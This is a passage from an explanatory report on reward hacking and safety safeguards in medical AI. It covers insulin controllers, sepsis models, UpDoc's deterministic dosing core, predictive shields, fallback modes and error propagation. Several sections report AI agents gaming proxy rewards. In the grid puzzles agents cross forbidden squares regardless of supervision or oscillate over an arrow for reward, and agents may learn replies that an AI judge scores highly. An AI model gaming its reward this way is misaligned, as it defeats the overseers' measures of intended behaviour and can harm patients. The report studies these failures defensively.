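Here μ_π and μ_β describe how often each policy produces each combination of state and action, χ² measures how much these frequencies differ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The weaker the correlation between proxy and true reward, the larger λ should be. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this approach gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, as long as the new policy avoids situations that the base policy never produces. For device makers, the lesson is to monitor patients' glucose as well as the doses, since every dose can look normal while the patient deteriorates.

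The experiment shows what can happen but not how often, because the researchers adjusted the training settings so that reward hacking would appear without a penalty. They also reported the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, but a developer who did not know the true reward could not identify that strength.

The study did not include a safety constraint, but its result suggests how one could fail. A controller that saves money by giving too little insulin leaves glucose too high, so it could easily satisfy a limit on time with *low* glucose. That limit would not protect the patient from the high glucose caused by optimising the proxy.

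Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, used the same environment and described the proxy as expected patient cost. They trained a controller to perform well under the worst reward function that still has the assumed correlation with the proxy. Its true reward was −48.2 thousand, almost identical to the −48.3 thousand they obtained from a more thoroughly trained version of the earlier method. Their controller did better in the worst case, scoring −1.71 on a normalised scale, compared with −8.79 for the earlier method. This protection is useful because any health index is an imperfect measure of health, but training took about 37 hours, compared with about 7 for the original method.

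An earlier study, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), reversed the two rewards. It used health risk as the proxy and the expected cost of treatment as the true reward, taking the viewpoint of a patient who struggles to afford insulin. Larger models reduced the risk of low glucose further but used more insulin, and their treatment cost more overall at $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit. The patients were healthier by the study's risk measure, so this result cannot be combined with the later ones as evidence of medical harm. It does show that the assessment of a model depends heavily on whose goal the designers treat as the true one.

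### Sepsis treatment learned from hospital records

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, became an early test case for reinforcement learning on patients' records. In 2018, Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published the "AI Clinician", a policy that chose doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. They trained it on intensive care records and rewarded it for patient survival. They estimated from past records that its choices were better on average than those of the treating doctors, but did not use it to treat anyone.

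Critics doubted that past records could support such estimates. Omer Gottesman and colleagues argued in 2019 that few patients' records can be used to evaluate a policy that recommends treatments doctors rarely gave. Doctors also treat sicker patients more aggressively, sometimes for reasons missing from the record, so software can mistake the severity of an illness for an effect of the drug. Gottesman and colleagues also warned that a system rewarded only for a proxy, such as reaching blood pressure targets, might cause long-term harm by giving too much vasopressor.

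Later researchers added explicit safety limits, but these caused new problems. *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (2024) tested a simple rule that applied a penalty whenever a patient received more than 2,000 mL of fluid in four hours or too high a dose of vasopressor. The penalty was the same for any amount over the limit, so once a patient had received more than 2,000 mL, continuing to 3,000 mL added no further penalty. The rule also applied the same limits to every patient, although the safe maximum dose of vasopressor may be zero for someone who cannot tolerate it.

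The quantity that a safety constraint limits can therefore be a flawed proxy too. Laidlaw and colleagues argue more generally that constraints shift the difficulty from designing a good reward to specifying good limits. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* proposes basing some limits on readily available measurements that are not included in SOFA, a common organ failure score. These limits could catch harm that SOFA misses, but someone still has to choose the measurements and thresholds.

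In 2024, Martijn Otten and colleagues still asked in the title of a systematic review whether reinforcement learning improves outcomes for critically ill patients.

### Language-model agents and hidden scores

Language-model agents can also earn a high score without behaving as intended. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested them on text versions of small grid puzzles from 2017. The agent receives an observed reward, while the researchers keep a hidden score of whether it behaved as intended. In one puzzle, a short route to the goal crosses a forbidden square. Crossing it always lowers the hidden score, but it lowers the observed reward only when a supervisor is present.

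Four models with no training on the puzzles all tended to take the short route, whether or not the supervisor was there. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on observed reward but 13.4 on the hidden score, each out of a maximum of about 40.

Some of this gap may arise because the instructions did not explain the goal or the rules. Çağatan and Zhao tested this in a boat-racing puzzle, where the agent earns reward for crossing arrows in the right direction but is meant to complete laps. Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9 to 22, still below the 48 that the related Thinking model scored without that instruction.

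A model could also get a good hidden score by accident. In a puzzle about accepting shutdown, the Thinking model did well because it mistook the shutdown square for an object to collect.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained four smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. Before training, these models had performed poorly and shown no comparable gap between observed reward and hidden score. After training, the largest reached about 40 on observed reward and 25 on the hidden score in the supervisor puzzle. In the boat race, the two largest learned to move back and forth over one arrow, earning about 22 in observed reward and almost nothing on the hidden score. Training created a gap in these small models, but they did not test whether it would widen the gap already present in larger ones.

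The trained models found an easy source of reward almost immediately, and training reinforced this behaviour before they tried the intended route. Neither prompts that encouraged exploration nor a longer memory of past moves fixed this. Training worked well in a different puzzle where the observed reward matched the goal, which suggests that the mismatch between reward and goal was a large part of the problem.

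None of the puzzles were medical, and much stronger models are now available. Still, a clinical agent could face a similar choice if developers reward it for closing cases, because marking a case complete may be easier than doing the work.

### Doctor-R1 and the safety veto

A safety rule can also be part of the reward. In *Doctor-R1*, Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to interview simulated patients and reach a diagnosis. After each turn, another model scored the reply from −5 to +5 on eight qualities, including safety, medical accuracy and empathy.

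A weighted average of those scores would let a pleasant manner compensate for dangerous advice. With Doctor-R1's weights, a reply with the worst possible safety score and perfect marks for everything else would earn 0.68 out of a maximum of 1. Lai and colleagues therefore added a veto. Any negative safety score sets the reward for that turn to −1, and a negative score for reasoning or accuracy sets it to −0.75.

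The veto prevents this averaging within a turn. But the agent learns to maximise its reward over the whole conversation, so several good turns could, in principle, still outweigh one dangerous reply. Lai and colleagues compare the veto to a *shield*, a filter that blocks unsafe actions while a system is running. But the veto only influences training, so it cannot stop the finished agent from giving bad advice.

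The veto also depends on a model's ability to recognise unsafe replies. The agent, the simulated patient and the judge all started from the same model, Qwen3-8B. If that model has not learned that two drugs interact dangerously, the agent may recommend them together and the judge may give the reply full marks for safety. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general weakness of training on an AI judge's verdicts. The reward does not penalise errors that the judge misses, and the agent can learn to produce replies that the judge scores highly, whether or not they are good.

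Lai and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's scores are only proxies for human expertise, and looked for outside evidence. The model's average score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark that GPT-4.1 graded, rose from 25.1 before training to 36.3 after. Two licensed physicians also rated its clinical skills highly. These results suggest that training improved more than the model's scores from its own judge.

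The gains were uneven. On a separate benchmark of medical questioning, its empathy score rose from 43 to 94, while its accuracy rose from 49 to 60. Without the turn-by-turn reward, its HealthBench average was 32.6, but removing that reward removes both the veto and the credit for good questions, so this comparison does not isolate the veto's effect.

### Proxies that institutions set

Hospitals and insurers create their own proxies when they judge an agent by messages closed, requests processed or tasks completed. Pan and colleagues' classification of flawed proxies fits these targets well. A target may weight the right things badly, for example by valuing speed too highly relative to correct orders. It may substitute a different goal, as when an insurer counts requests processed instead of patients who received appropriate care. Or it may cover too little, as when a hospital counts episodes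 of low glucose on the ward but not after discharge.

The patient advocacy tests by Vasudevan and colleagues showed that an agent can complete its task and still break the rules. The tests did not train agents on the scores, so they do not demonstrate reward hacking. But if a developer used the pass rates from Chen and colleagues' enrolment tasks as a reward, the agent would get no credit for respecting a refusal.

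The best-known harm from a proxy in real healthcare came from a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for extra care. It predicted future healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs because the health system spent less on them than on equally sick white patients. Laidlaw and colleagues cite this study among the real-world harms of reward hacking, but the case fits their formal definition poorly, since the main fault was the choice of proxy and no agent had learned to exploit it.

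Nobody appears to have traced harm from a marketed medical device to a learned policy that exploited its reward. The evidence for that mechanism comes from simulated patients and puzzles, while the sepsis research relied on past records. The lack of known cases is only weakly reassuring, because marketed insulin systems have mostly used engineer-designed control rules, so few devices could have failed this way. Incident reports are also more likely to describe the dose and the injury than the objective the developer optimised.

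Automatic detection is not yet dependable either. In simulations of traffic and an epidemic, Pan and colleagues tested detectors that compared a new policy's actions with those of a trusted one. Each detector performed close to chance on at least one task.

A simpler precaution is to keep a separate safety measure that nobody uses as a target. For the potassium agent, a hospital could count the patients who end up with too much potassium and review the worst cases individually. If that number rises along with the agent's score, the hospital should stop tuning the agent to the score.

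## Safety limits enforced outside the learned component

Penalties and constraints in training cannot stop a finished controller from choosing a dangerous dose, so engineers also put limits in separate software that the learned component cannot change. They can use fixed rules to calculate the dose (a *deterministic core*), filter the controller's choices as it runs (a *shield*), or monitor the device and switch it to simpler behaviour when something goes wrong (a *fallback mode*).

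These safeguards protect the patient only under certain conditions. A deterministic core needs correct data, a forecasting shield needs accurate forecasts, and a fallback mode works only if the device detects the fault in time.

### UpDoc and the deterministic core

A deterministic core always produces the same clinical decision from the same inputs. A language model may collect those inputs from the patient, but it does not calculate the dose.

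UpDoc, which the FDA cleared on December 23, 2025, has this structure. It helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for the product, its cloud software consists of a Conversation Service, also called the UpDoc Agent, and a Clinical Service. An adjustment works as follows:

1. A clinician enters the patient's plan in a web portal. The plan sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose target, the algorithm for changing the dose, and the response to symptoms or to high and low readings.
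2. The patient reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and insulin taken, by typing, chatting or speaking to the Conversation Service. A glucose meter or sensor can also send readings directly.
3. The Clinical Service computes the next dose from these data and the clinician's plan.
4. The patient receives the new dose or, if the plan calls for it, an instruction to eat something sweet, contact the clinician or seek medical attention.

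The company's summary, which the FDA (2025) published with the clearance letter, describes further limits. By default, one adjustment can change the dose by at most 20%, although the clinician can choose a different limit. The dose can rise only every 3 to 10 days, depending on the insulin. It can fall daily, but repeated decreases trigger clinician review. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, the system locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

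This design guarantees that the plan and the recorded data determine the dose. If the dosing code is correct, neither the patient's messages nor the language model's output can raise the dose above the clinician's maximum. Engineers can also test the code on many readings and plans and know that it will behave the same way in use, which they cannot know about a language model.

The guarantee does not cover the plan itself. If a clinician sets a maximum that is too high for a frail patient, the software will still apply it. Some newer products skip clinician setup. DreaMed Diabetes' *DreaMed Receives FDA Clearance for MODI* (2026) describes an app that recommends insulin doses without a clinician configuring the initial settings, so its algorithm must also find a suitable starting point.

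### The evidence behind the clearance

The FDA lists clinical studies of UpDoc as "not applicable", and the company did no clinical testing for the submission. The FDA cleared the product because it was substantially equivalent to d-Nav, an existing insulin dose calculator, and passed software, cybersecurity and usability tests. By comparison, the FDA reviewed a 13-week study of 289 users before clearing Insulet's SmartAdjust, which doses insulin automatically, for people with type 2 diabetes.

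UpDoc's founders had led an earlier trial at Stanford. In *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023), 16 patients used a smart speaker that adjusted their once-daily insulin under a plan their clinician had chosen, and another 16 received usual care. After eight weeks, 81% of the speaker group had their glucose under control, compared with 25% of the usual-care group. The speaker group had 11 mild episodes of low glucose and the usual-care group had 10. Nobody had a severe episode.

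The trial was small, and the patients reported most of the data themselves. Glucose also rose in the usual-care group, which may exaggerate the benefit. DHInsights' *With UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (2026) presents the trial as evidence for UpDoc's technology, but the trial used fixed rules on Amazon's Alexa, not a large language model. It therefore supports frequent, rule-based adjustment by voice but cannot show how reliably a language model would collect the data.

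The FDA's documents do not mention a language model. That information comes from the company, UpDoc (2026), which in June 2026 announced FDA clearance for what it called the first software device to use patient-facing large language models. *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, links the announcement to the December clearance. *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), from the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, is less certain and suggests that UpDoc may have been referring to a newer clearance.

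In September 2026, MedTech Dive still reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. A health department spokesperson told the publication that the FDA had not yet authorised a device enabled by generative AI. Both accounts could be true if the FDA regards the dose calculator as the regulated function and the conversation as data entry, but that is a guess.

The clearance also covers future versions of UpDoc through a predetermined change control plan, which lists changes that can be made without a new submission. These include changing the highest dose a clinician can configure, adding carbohydrate counting and accepting data in new ways. According to the FDA, every change must keep the dosing logic deterministic and leave the core clinical decision-making unchanged. The updated software must pass all its tests, and data imported from a new source must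 exactly match values entered by hand.

These conditions prevent the company from using a language model to calculate doses under the plan. They protect less against a badly chosen number, because a calculator with a higher maximum dose is still deterministic.

### When the right rule gets the wrong number

Suppose a patient's plan raises the insulin dose by 20% when average morning glucose is above 130 mg/dL. The patient's readings are about 115, but the software transcribes "one fifteen" as "one fifty". The Clinical Service then raises the dose from 20 units to 24, which would be correct at a glucose of 150, but this patient did not need more insulin.

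The 20% limit keeps the dose change from one such mistake small. But if the software misrecognized the spoken readings before every adjustment, four 20% increases three days apart would double the dose (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07). The clinician's maximum or a correctly recorded low reading might stop the rise.

Innolitics also says that when fixed code calculates the dose, the main risk is that the language model extracts the wrong facts or sends them to the wrong place. Symptoms may be harder to capture than numbers. If a patient says, "I was a bit shaky last night, but I'm fine now," and the Conversation Service records no symptoms, the lock will not activate, even though shakiness is a common sign of low glucose.

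A voice system can also tell the patient the wrong dose, saying "fifty" when the calculator produced fifteen. Designers can reduce these risks by having the system take readings directly from the meter, repeat each spoken value for the patient to confirm, and display the calculated dose on screen without letting the language model rewrite it.

The potassium agent could use the same structure. The language model would interpret the doctor's request, and fixed code would calculate the dose from the hospital's protocol. The code should fetch the potassium result directly from the laboratory system, because if it accepts a number that the agent has copied, any copying error will go into the dose calculation.

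### Controllers that are safe only for familiar patients

A deterministic core suits treatments that clinicians can write down as rules. Developers who want a learned controller to choose the dose need another way to catch its mistakes. A safety constraint imposed during training is not enough, because it holds only for the kinds of patient in the training data.

Kwon, Lamp and Feng measured how much safety a controller loses with new patients in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026). They simulated nine groups of patients: children, adolescents and adults, each with type 1 diabetes, type 2 diabetes treated with a pump, or type 2 diabetes without one. In each group, they trained controllers on a single patient using eight algorithms that limit expected harm. They then ran each controller for seven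 simulated days on nine patients it had not encountered. Every five minutes, the controller could recommend insulin, carbohydrate, both or neither, but it did not control background insulin.

The main measure was *time in range*, the share of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Kwon and colleagues also calculated a risk index that rises when glucose is too low or too high. They considered a controller safe if it kept patients in range more than 80% of the time with a risk index below 5.

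Seven of the eight algorithms met both targets on the training patients, with 83% to 89% of time in range. On new patients, none of the seven met either target. Their time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points, to between 74% and 78%, and the risk index rose by 1.6 to 2.8. The eighth, PCPO, reached only 37% time in range on its training patients.

Training on one patient makes this a severe test. A manufacturer would normally use many more, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about any real device. The direction is more informative because the simulated patients differed in traits the controllers could not observe, such as how quickly they absorbed insulin, and real patients differ in these ways too.

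### How the predictive shield works

Kwon and colleagues then added a shield that checks the controller's options before the simulated patient receives a recommendation. A second learned model forecasts the patient's glucose. It combines patterns learned from many simulated records and weights them to fit the patient's recent readings, so it can adapt without retraining. What the shield does depends on current glucose:

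- **Below 60 mg/dL**, it favours giving carbohydrate, such as 15 grams, and penalises every insulin dose. This rule does not use the forecast.
- **From 60 to just under 80 mg/dL**, it pauses the forecasting check and largely leaves the decision to the controller.
- **At 80 mg/dL or above**, it takes the insulin doses that the controller is most likely to choose and pairs each one with every carbohydrate option. It forecasts glucose for each pair, then penalises any pair whose forecast drops below 80 or rises above an upper limit set somewhat below 180.

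A separate fixed rule penalises larger insulin doses whenever glucose is between 70 and 180.

Clinicians treat glucose below 70 mg/dL as low, so the 80 mg/dL threshold leaves a 10 mg/dL margin for forecasting errors. Kwon and colleagues added the pause because small noise near the threshold made the shield overreact, for example by repeatedly recommending carbohydrate.

The shield activated in 28% to 34% of decisions made by the seven algorithms that had trained successfully, so the improvement in safety depended heavily on the shield.

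### Why a penalty gives no absolute guarantee

The shield changes the probability of each action without removing any action completely. If π(a|s) is the probability that the controller chooses action *a* in state *s*, the shielded probability is:

π_shielded(a|s) = Softmax(log π(a|s) + M(s, a))

Softmax rescales the results so the probabilities add up to 1. M is 0 for an action the shield accepts and −5, −10 or −15 for one it penalises, whichever worked best for each algorithm in validation.

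Suppose the controller assigns a 90% probability to a dangerous dose and 10% to a safe one. A penalty of −5 on the dangerous dose multiplies its weight by e⁻⁵, or about 0.007. After rescaling, a controller that samples from these probabilities still chooses the dangerous dose about 6% of the time. A penalty of −15 cuts this to about three in a million.

The shield also runs forecasts only for the insulin doses to which the controller assigns the highest probability. If the shield penalises all of these doses, the probability can shift to doses it never checked.

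The pause creates another gap because low glucose begins at 70, inside the range where the shield has stopped forecasting. In the experiments, the simulator withheld insulin when the sensor reading was below 70. A real device would need its own rule to do this.

Kwon and colleagues prove a limited guarantee. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − α, the model never overestimates glucose by more than ε during the forecast period. If the shield permits an action only when the lowest forecast is at least 70 + ε, actual glucose will stay at or above 70 during that period with probability at least 1 − α. For example, if ε = 10, the lowest forecast must be at least 80, so actual glucose is at least 70 even if the forecast is 10 too high.

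The proof is simple, but its assumption may not hold. Kwon and colleagues set the margin at 10 mg/dL, about twice the model's typical error in their main forecasting test. In another test, on unseen patients, the average error ranged from about 8 mg/dL in adults with type 2 diabetes to 30 mg/dL in children with type 1. Only overestimates undermine the guarantee, and these averages also include underestimates, but the margin still looks far too small for the children.

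The guarantee also applies to one decision at a time. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 2,016 decisions in a week, so even a small α per decision could add up to a substantial weekly risk.

The shield can block an action completely by setting its probability to zero. But this guarantee covers only the device's actions, and glucose can still fall after a permitted dose if the patient exercises or skips a meal.

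### Fixed rules compared with forecasts

Kwon and colleagues compared their shield with a simpler one based on fixed rules. Below 70 mg/dL, the rule-based shield forces the patient to take carbohydrate and blocks insulin. It also blocks insulin doses when glucose is below 100 and falling. Above 250, it forces a correcting dose unless the patient already has at least 2 units of active insulin. These are the results for two of the algorithms, CPO and PPO-Lag, on unseen patients with type 1 diabetes:

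| Controller | Shield | Low-glucose events | High-glucose events | Risk index (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | None | 12.4% | 0.3% | 4.82 |
| CPO | Rule-based | 1.8% | 7.1% | 6.00 |
| CPO | Predictive | 5.5% | 0.2% | 3.23 |
| PPO-Lag | None | 13.3% | 2.0% | 5.49 |
| PPO-Lag | Rule-based | 3.5% | 14.2% | 9.35 |
| PPO-Lag | Predictive | 4.0% | 2.4% | 3.90 |

The rule-based shield prevented the most glucose lows but caused many more highs, and the overall risk index got worse. Kwon and colleagues describe a cycle in which the shield forces an insulin dose that lowers glucose too far, then gives carbohydrate that raises it again. The simulator may have made this worse because it waived the usual one-hour wait between meals when glucose was below 70 mg/dL, so the shield could feed patients repeatedly before the first portion took effect.

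This comparison should not count against the low-glucose protection in commercial pumps. Those pumps can suspend insulin, but they cannot make anyone eat.

The predictive shield achieved a better balance. Its largest gains came in type 2 diabetes treated with a pump, where it raised CPO's time in range from 82% to 95%. Kwon and colleagues write that it consistently reduced both low and high glucose, but their type 1 results show slightly more high-glucose events with four of the eight algorithms, including PPO-Lag. For patients without a pump, it also made glucose more variable with three algorithms. The researchers attribute this variability to the abrupt rise in glucose from rescue carbohydrate.

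Whether the predictive shield is safer depends on how much worse low blood glucose is than high. A manufacturer might accept more highs for a patient who lives alone and does not feel lows coming on. The risk index uses one weighting of lows against highs, which may not suit every patient.

Several features of the experiment probably make the forecasts look better than they would in real use. The model had the time and size of the next scheduled meal, which a real device has only if the patient enters them. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that unannounced meals and acute stress could invalidate the predictions. The main tests also assumed that patients followed every recommendation the simulator accepted. When patients followed only half of them, the shield still increased time in range, but by just 2 to 5 percentage points.

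The averages also don't show how much results varied between training runs. For patients without a pump, CPO with the predictive shield had low-glucose events at an average rate of 9.7%, with a standard deviation of 16.6 points across three runs, so at least one run must have had a much higher rate than the others.

Forecasting also takes more computing. Test runs that took 2 to 11 seconds without a shield took 84 to 434 seconds with the predictive shield and 25 to 34 seconds with the rule-based one. A device that makes one decision every five minutes could probably tolerate this delay, but a small battery-powered pump has less computing power than the servers in the study.

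A sensible design might use forecasts to choose among ordinary doses and a few hard limits to block extreme ones. Kwon and colleagues found that rules could work better than forecasts when the underlying controller was very poor, because their predictive shield only adjusts the controller's preferences. Hard limits would still apply if the controller or the forecasting model failed.

### Monitors and fallback modes

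Sometimes the device should stop relying on its controller. A monitor watches the sensor, the controller and the pump or other delivery mechanism. When it detects a fault, it switches the device to a simpler mode and alerts the user.

Engineers already have guidance on safety limits for *physiologic closed-loop* devices, which measure something in the patient's body and automatically adjust treatment in response. Examples include insulin systems, ventilators that regulate oxygen and machines that control the depth of anaesthesia. The FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), recommends that manufacturers follow IEC 60601-1-10, the international standard for these controllers, or an equivalent method.

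The FDA takes its definition of a fallback mode from the standard: the mode or state that a device enters when it stops operating because it has detected a fault. Its recommendations cover the switch as well as the mode itself:

- Manufacturers should describe every fallback mode when they apply to market the device.
- They should define the conditions for entering and leaving each automated mode, and show these to the user.
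- The user should be able to tell which mode the device is in and when it changes.
- Switching between control algorithms should not harm the treatment.
- Some devices may need to monitor their sensors and delivery mechanisms, so that they can change to a backup sensor or a fallback mode after a fault.
- If manufacturers run clinical studies, they should record how users respond to faults and fallback modes.

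The right fallback depends on the treatment. An insulin pump that loses its sensor might return to a background rate that the clinician set earlier. Stopping insulin completely is safer if glucose is low, but within hours it becomes dangerous for someone with type 1 diabetes, who makes almost no insulin. A ventilator can't simply stop, and a patient may wake during surgery if an anaesthesia machine stops delivering the drug. The FDA notes that safe measures differ between patient groups, settings and clinical workflows.

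A simpler fallback mode can guarantee safety only if the monitor detects the fault, the switch happens soon enough, and the fallback is safe for the patient's condition at that moment. For example, if glucose is 100 mg/dL and falling by 2 mg/dL per minute, it will reach 70 mg/dL in 15 minutes. A monitor that waits for three unusual readings, five minutes apart, can use up all of that time.

Learned controllers raise a further difficulty, because the standard's definition depends on detecting a fault. The controllers that Kwon and colleagues tested on new patients ran as designed but made worse decisions. A monitor that checks only for missing signals or a blocked pump would have detected no fault.

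A manufacturer could have the device test the controller's performance, for example by comparing its glucose forecasts with the readings that follow, and enter a fallback mode if the errors stay large. The manufacturer would need to set the error threshold carefully, because a device that falls back too often leaves the patient to manage the treatment by hand. In its guidance, the FDA makes no specific recommendations on the machine-learning aspects of a device's design, but it asks manufacturers to describe the model and its training data and advises them to discuss their design and testing plans with the agency.

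The monitor also needs its own source of information. If it relies on the same glucose sensor as the controller, it cannot detect a false reading that looks plausible.

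## How an error passes from one component to the next

*Error propagation* occurs when an error in one component passes to later components that rely on its output. Hospital programs often depend on the same data, just as an insulin system's controller and monitor may use the same sensor. One program reads a laboratory result, another calculates a dose from it and another files a note, and each usually treats its input as correct.

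*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) borrows three terms from the engineering of dependable computers. A *fault* is a possible cause of an error, such as a search that matches only surnames. An *error* is the resulting wrong value or belief inside the system. A *failure* occurs when the system does something it should not, such as giving a patient an unnecessary drug. An error can stay in a record for days before it causes a failure, and until then someone can still remove it.

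### One wrong chart

Suppose a doctor asks the potassium agent to check Anna Morgan's potassium and replace it if it is low. Alan Morgan is on the same ward, and the hospital has not limited the agent's reading tools to one patient.

| Step | What happens | Why it looks correct | What could catch the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the record | The agent searches for "Morgan" and opens Alan's chart | The surname and ward match | Comparing the chart's hospital number with Anna's |
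| Read the result | It reads a potassium of 2.9 mmol/L, which is low | The result is genuine and recent | Comparing it with Anna's result from yesterday, 4.8 |
| Calculate the dose | Fixed code applies the hospital's protocol to 2.9 | The dose is right for 2.9 | Having the code fetch Anna's result itself |
| Place the order | The order form takes Anna's identity from the request, so the order goes to her | The dose is within limits and the doctor may prescribe it | A doctor or pharmacist looking up Anna's own result |
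| File a note | The agent writes in Anna's record that her potassium was 2.9 | The note agrees with the order | Tracing the note back to the laboratory result, which is Alan's |

The next morning, another agent prepares Anna's discharge. It finds the note, lists low potassium among her problems and proposes a supplement for her to take home. Anna's kidneys clear potassium slowly, so the supplement could be dangerous. Alan, whose potassium really is low, has had no treatment.

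The agent made its mistake when it opened the chart. Every later step was reasonable given the wrong input, so an engineer who tested the dose calculator or the order form alone would find nothing wrong. The order form's identity safeguard attached Anna's name to a dose based on Alan's blood test, and the hospital needed the same safeguard on the test result.

The stored note also makes the error harder to recognise. A pharmacist who doubts the order can find a note that supports it, and by the next day a discharge summary that supports both. The order, note and summary all come from one reading of the wrong chart, but they look like three separate pieces of evidence.

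*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) argues that testing parts separately, even with some integration tests, cannot establish that an agentic system is safe, because failures often arise from the way its planner, memory, tools and users work together. Of the 262 papers it classifies on validating such systems, 105 deal mainly with how agents behave, the largest group. Only 14 deal mainly with whether a system stays valid over time, which is arguably the category that covers a misleading stored note. These counts show how much researchers have published on each topic, not how good the work is. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Baydili, Tasci and colleagues, 2026) similarly suggests that evaluators of clinical AI may need to assess a whole sequence of models, data sources, tools and human interventions.

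### How small error rates add up

Suppose each of the five steps is correct 98% of the time, the steps fail independently, and no later step repairs an error. The chance that a run contains no error is then 0.98⁵, or about 90.4%, so about 9.6% of runs contain at least one error.

A task with more steps is more likely to contain an error. If each step is correct 98% of the time, about a third of twenty-step runs would contain an error. For only 1% of five-step runs to contain one, each step would have to be correct 99.8% of the time.

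A hospital might add two checks, each of which misses 20% of errors. If the checks fail independently, both miss an error 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, and the share of runs with an undetected error falls to 9.6% × 4%, or about 0.4%. But if both checks read the same corrupted record, they may miss the same errors. In that case the second check adds nothing, and the share is 9.6% × 20%, or about 1.9%.

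Most real pairs of checks fall somewhere between these extremes. Let *m* be the chance that the second check misses an error that the first has already missed:

share of runs with an undetected error = 0.096 × 0.2 × *m*

| How the checks relate | *m* | Undetected errors per 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | About 4 |
| Partly dependent | 0.5 | About 10 |
| Both miss the same errors | 1 | About 19 |

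Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when several supposedly independent safeguards fail for the same reason. Adding more safeguards with the same weakness does not help. A third check that reads the same corrupted record would leave the figure at 19, whereas an independent third check would bring it below one.

In the Morgan case, two reviewers who read only the agent's summary, "Anna Morgan, potassium 2.9", would both approve the dose, whether they were two different language models or a model and a tired doctor. A single reviewer who looked up Anna's result by her hospital number would see 4.8. When designers count their safeguards, they should therefore check where each one gets its information.

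The 98% and 80% figures are only illustrations. Real steps differ in reliability, and many errors are harmless. Separate data sources do not guarantee that two checks will err independently, since both may be unreliable for the same unusual patient.

### False low readings from a glucose sensor

A fault in some glucose sensors shows how much can depend on one measurement. On November 24, 2025, Abbott (2025) announced a correction for some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors after internal testing found that they could read lower than the true glucose level. MedTech Dive reported that the correction covered about 3 million sensors in the United States and that Abbott had traced the fault to one production line.

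The FDA's first alert listed 736 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the problem as of November 14, 2025. According to MedTech Dive, 57 of those injuries and none of the deaths occurred in the United States. The FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*, updated on February 4, 2026, raised the total to 860 serious injuries as of January 7, with deaths still at seven, and placed the recall in the most serious class. Abbott reported these injuries and deaths as associated with the sensors, but the reports do not establish that a false reading caused each one.

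In the notice, the FDA describes a danger that arises through people's decisions, since someone who trusts a false low reading may eat too much carbohydrate, or skip or delay insulin. The FDA mentions connected devices only when it refers users of connected insulin devices to the device manual for help finding the sensor's serial number, and when it describes the sensor's intended use, which covers connected devices with which "the user manually controls actions for therapy decisions".

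The notice does not state that an automated insulin system responded to a false reading or that any injured person was using such a system. The 860 injuries therefore cannot be counted as failures of automated insulin delivery.

In New Zealand, the Libre 3 Plus sensor can work with the YpsoPump to deliver insulin automatically, according to *Dexcom G6 CGM being retired*, a page from Pharmac, the country's medicines funding agency. The regulator's first alert, Medsafe's *Recall of FreeStyle Libre 3 Plus CGM sensors (some batches only)* (2025), mentioned only decisions made by people. A later notice to medical practices, Pinnacle Health's *Freestyle Libre 3 Plus sensor manufacturing issue*, warned that false low readings could reduce insulin delivery for people who use the YpsoPump with the CamAPS control system. Their glucose and ketones could then rise very high while the sensor still showed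 a low value.

The same New Zealand notice mentions reports of intensive care admissions for diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid that occurs when the body has too little insulin. It does not identify those patients as pump users, so while it supports the mechanism, it does not connect it to a particular injury.

If the glucose sensor in an automated insulin system reads too low, the controller holds back insulin, the display makes this look correct, and the high-glucose alarm stays silent because it uses the same reading. No component has detected a fault, so nothing triggers a fallback mode. A finger-prick test gives an independent measurement, and both the FDA and Pinnacle Health recommend one when the sensor reading does not match how the person feels, but this helps only people who suspect a problem. Someone who replaces the sensor without testing may pick another from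 the same faulty batch.

The warnings also had to reach people. Medsafe told health professionals that they did not need to contact patients proactively, because patients would have received a message in the app. Pinnacle Health later reported that some users had apparently not received or understood the earlier notices, and that suppliers had probably sent out some affected sensors after the recall. It said health services were contacting about 1,800 users.

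### What later agents do with an error

The three studies described here measured how errors travel between language-model agents, using general-knowledge topics, questions based mostly on Wikipedia and textbook facts, and web research and programming tasks. None used clinical tasks, so their results are better evidence of how errors spread than of how often a hospital agent would fail.

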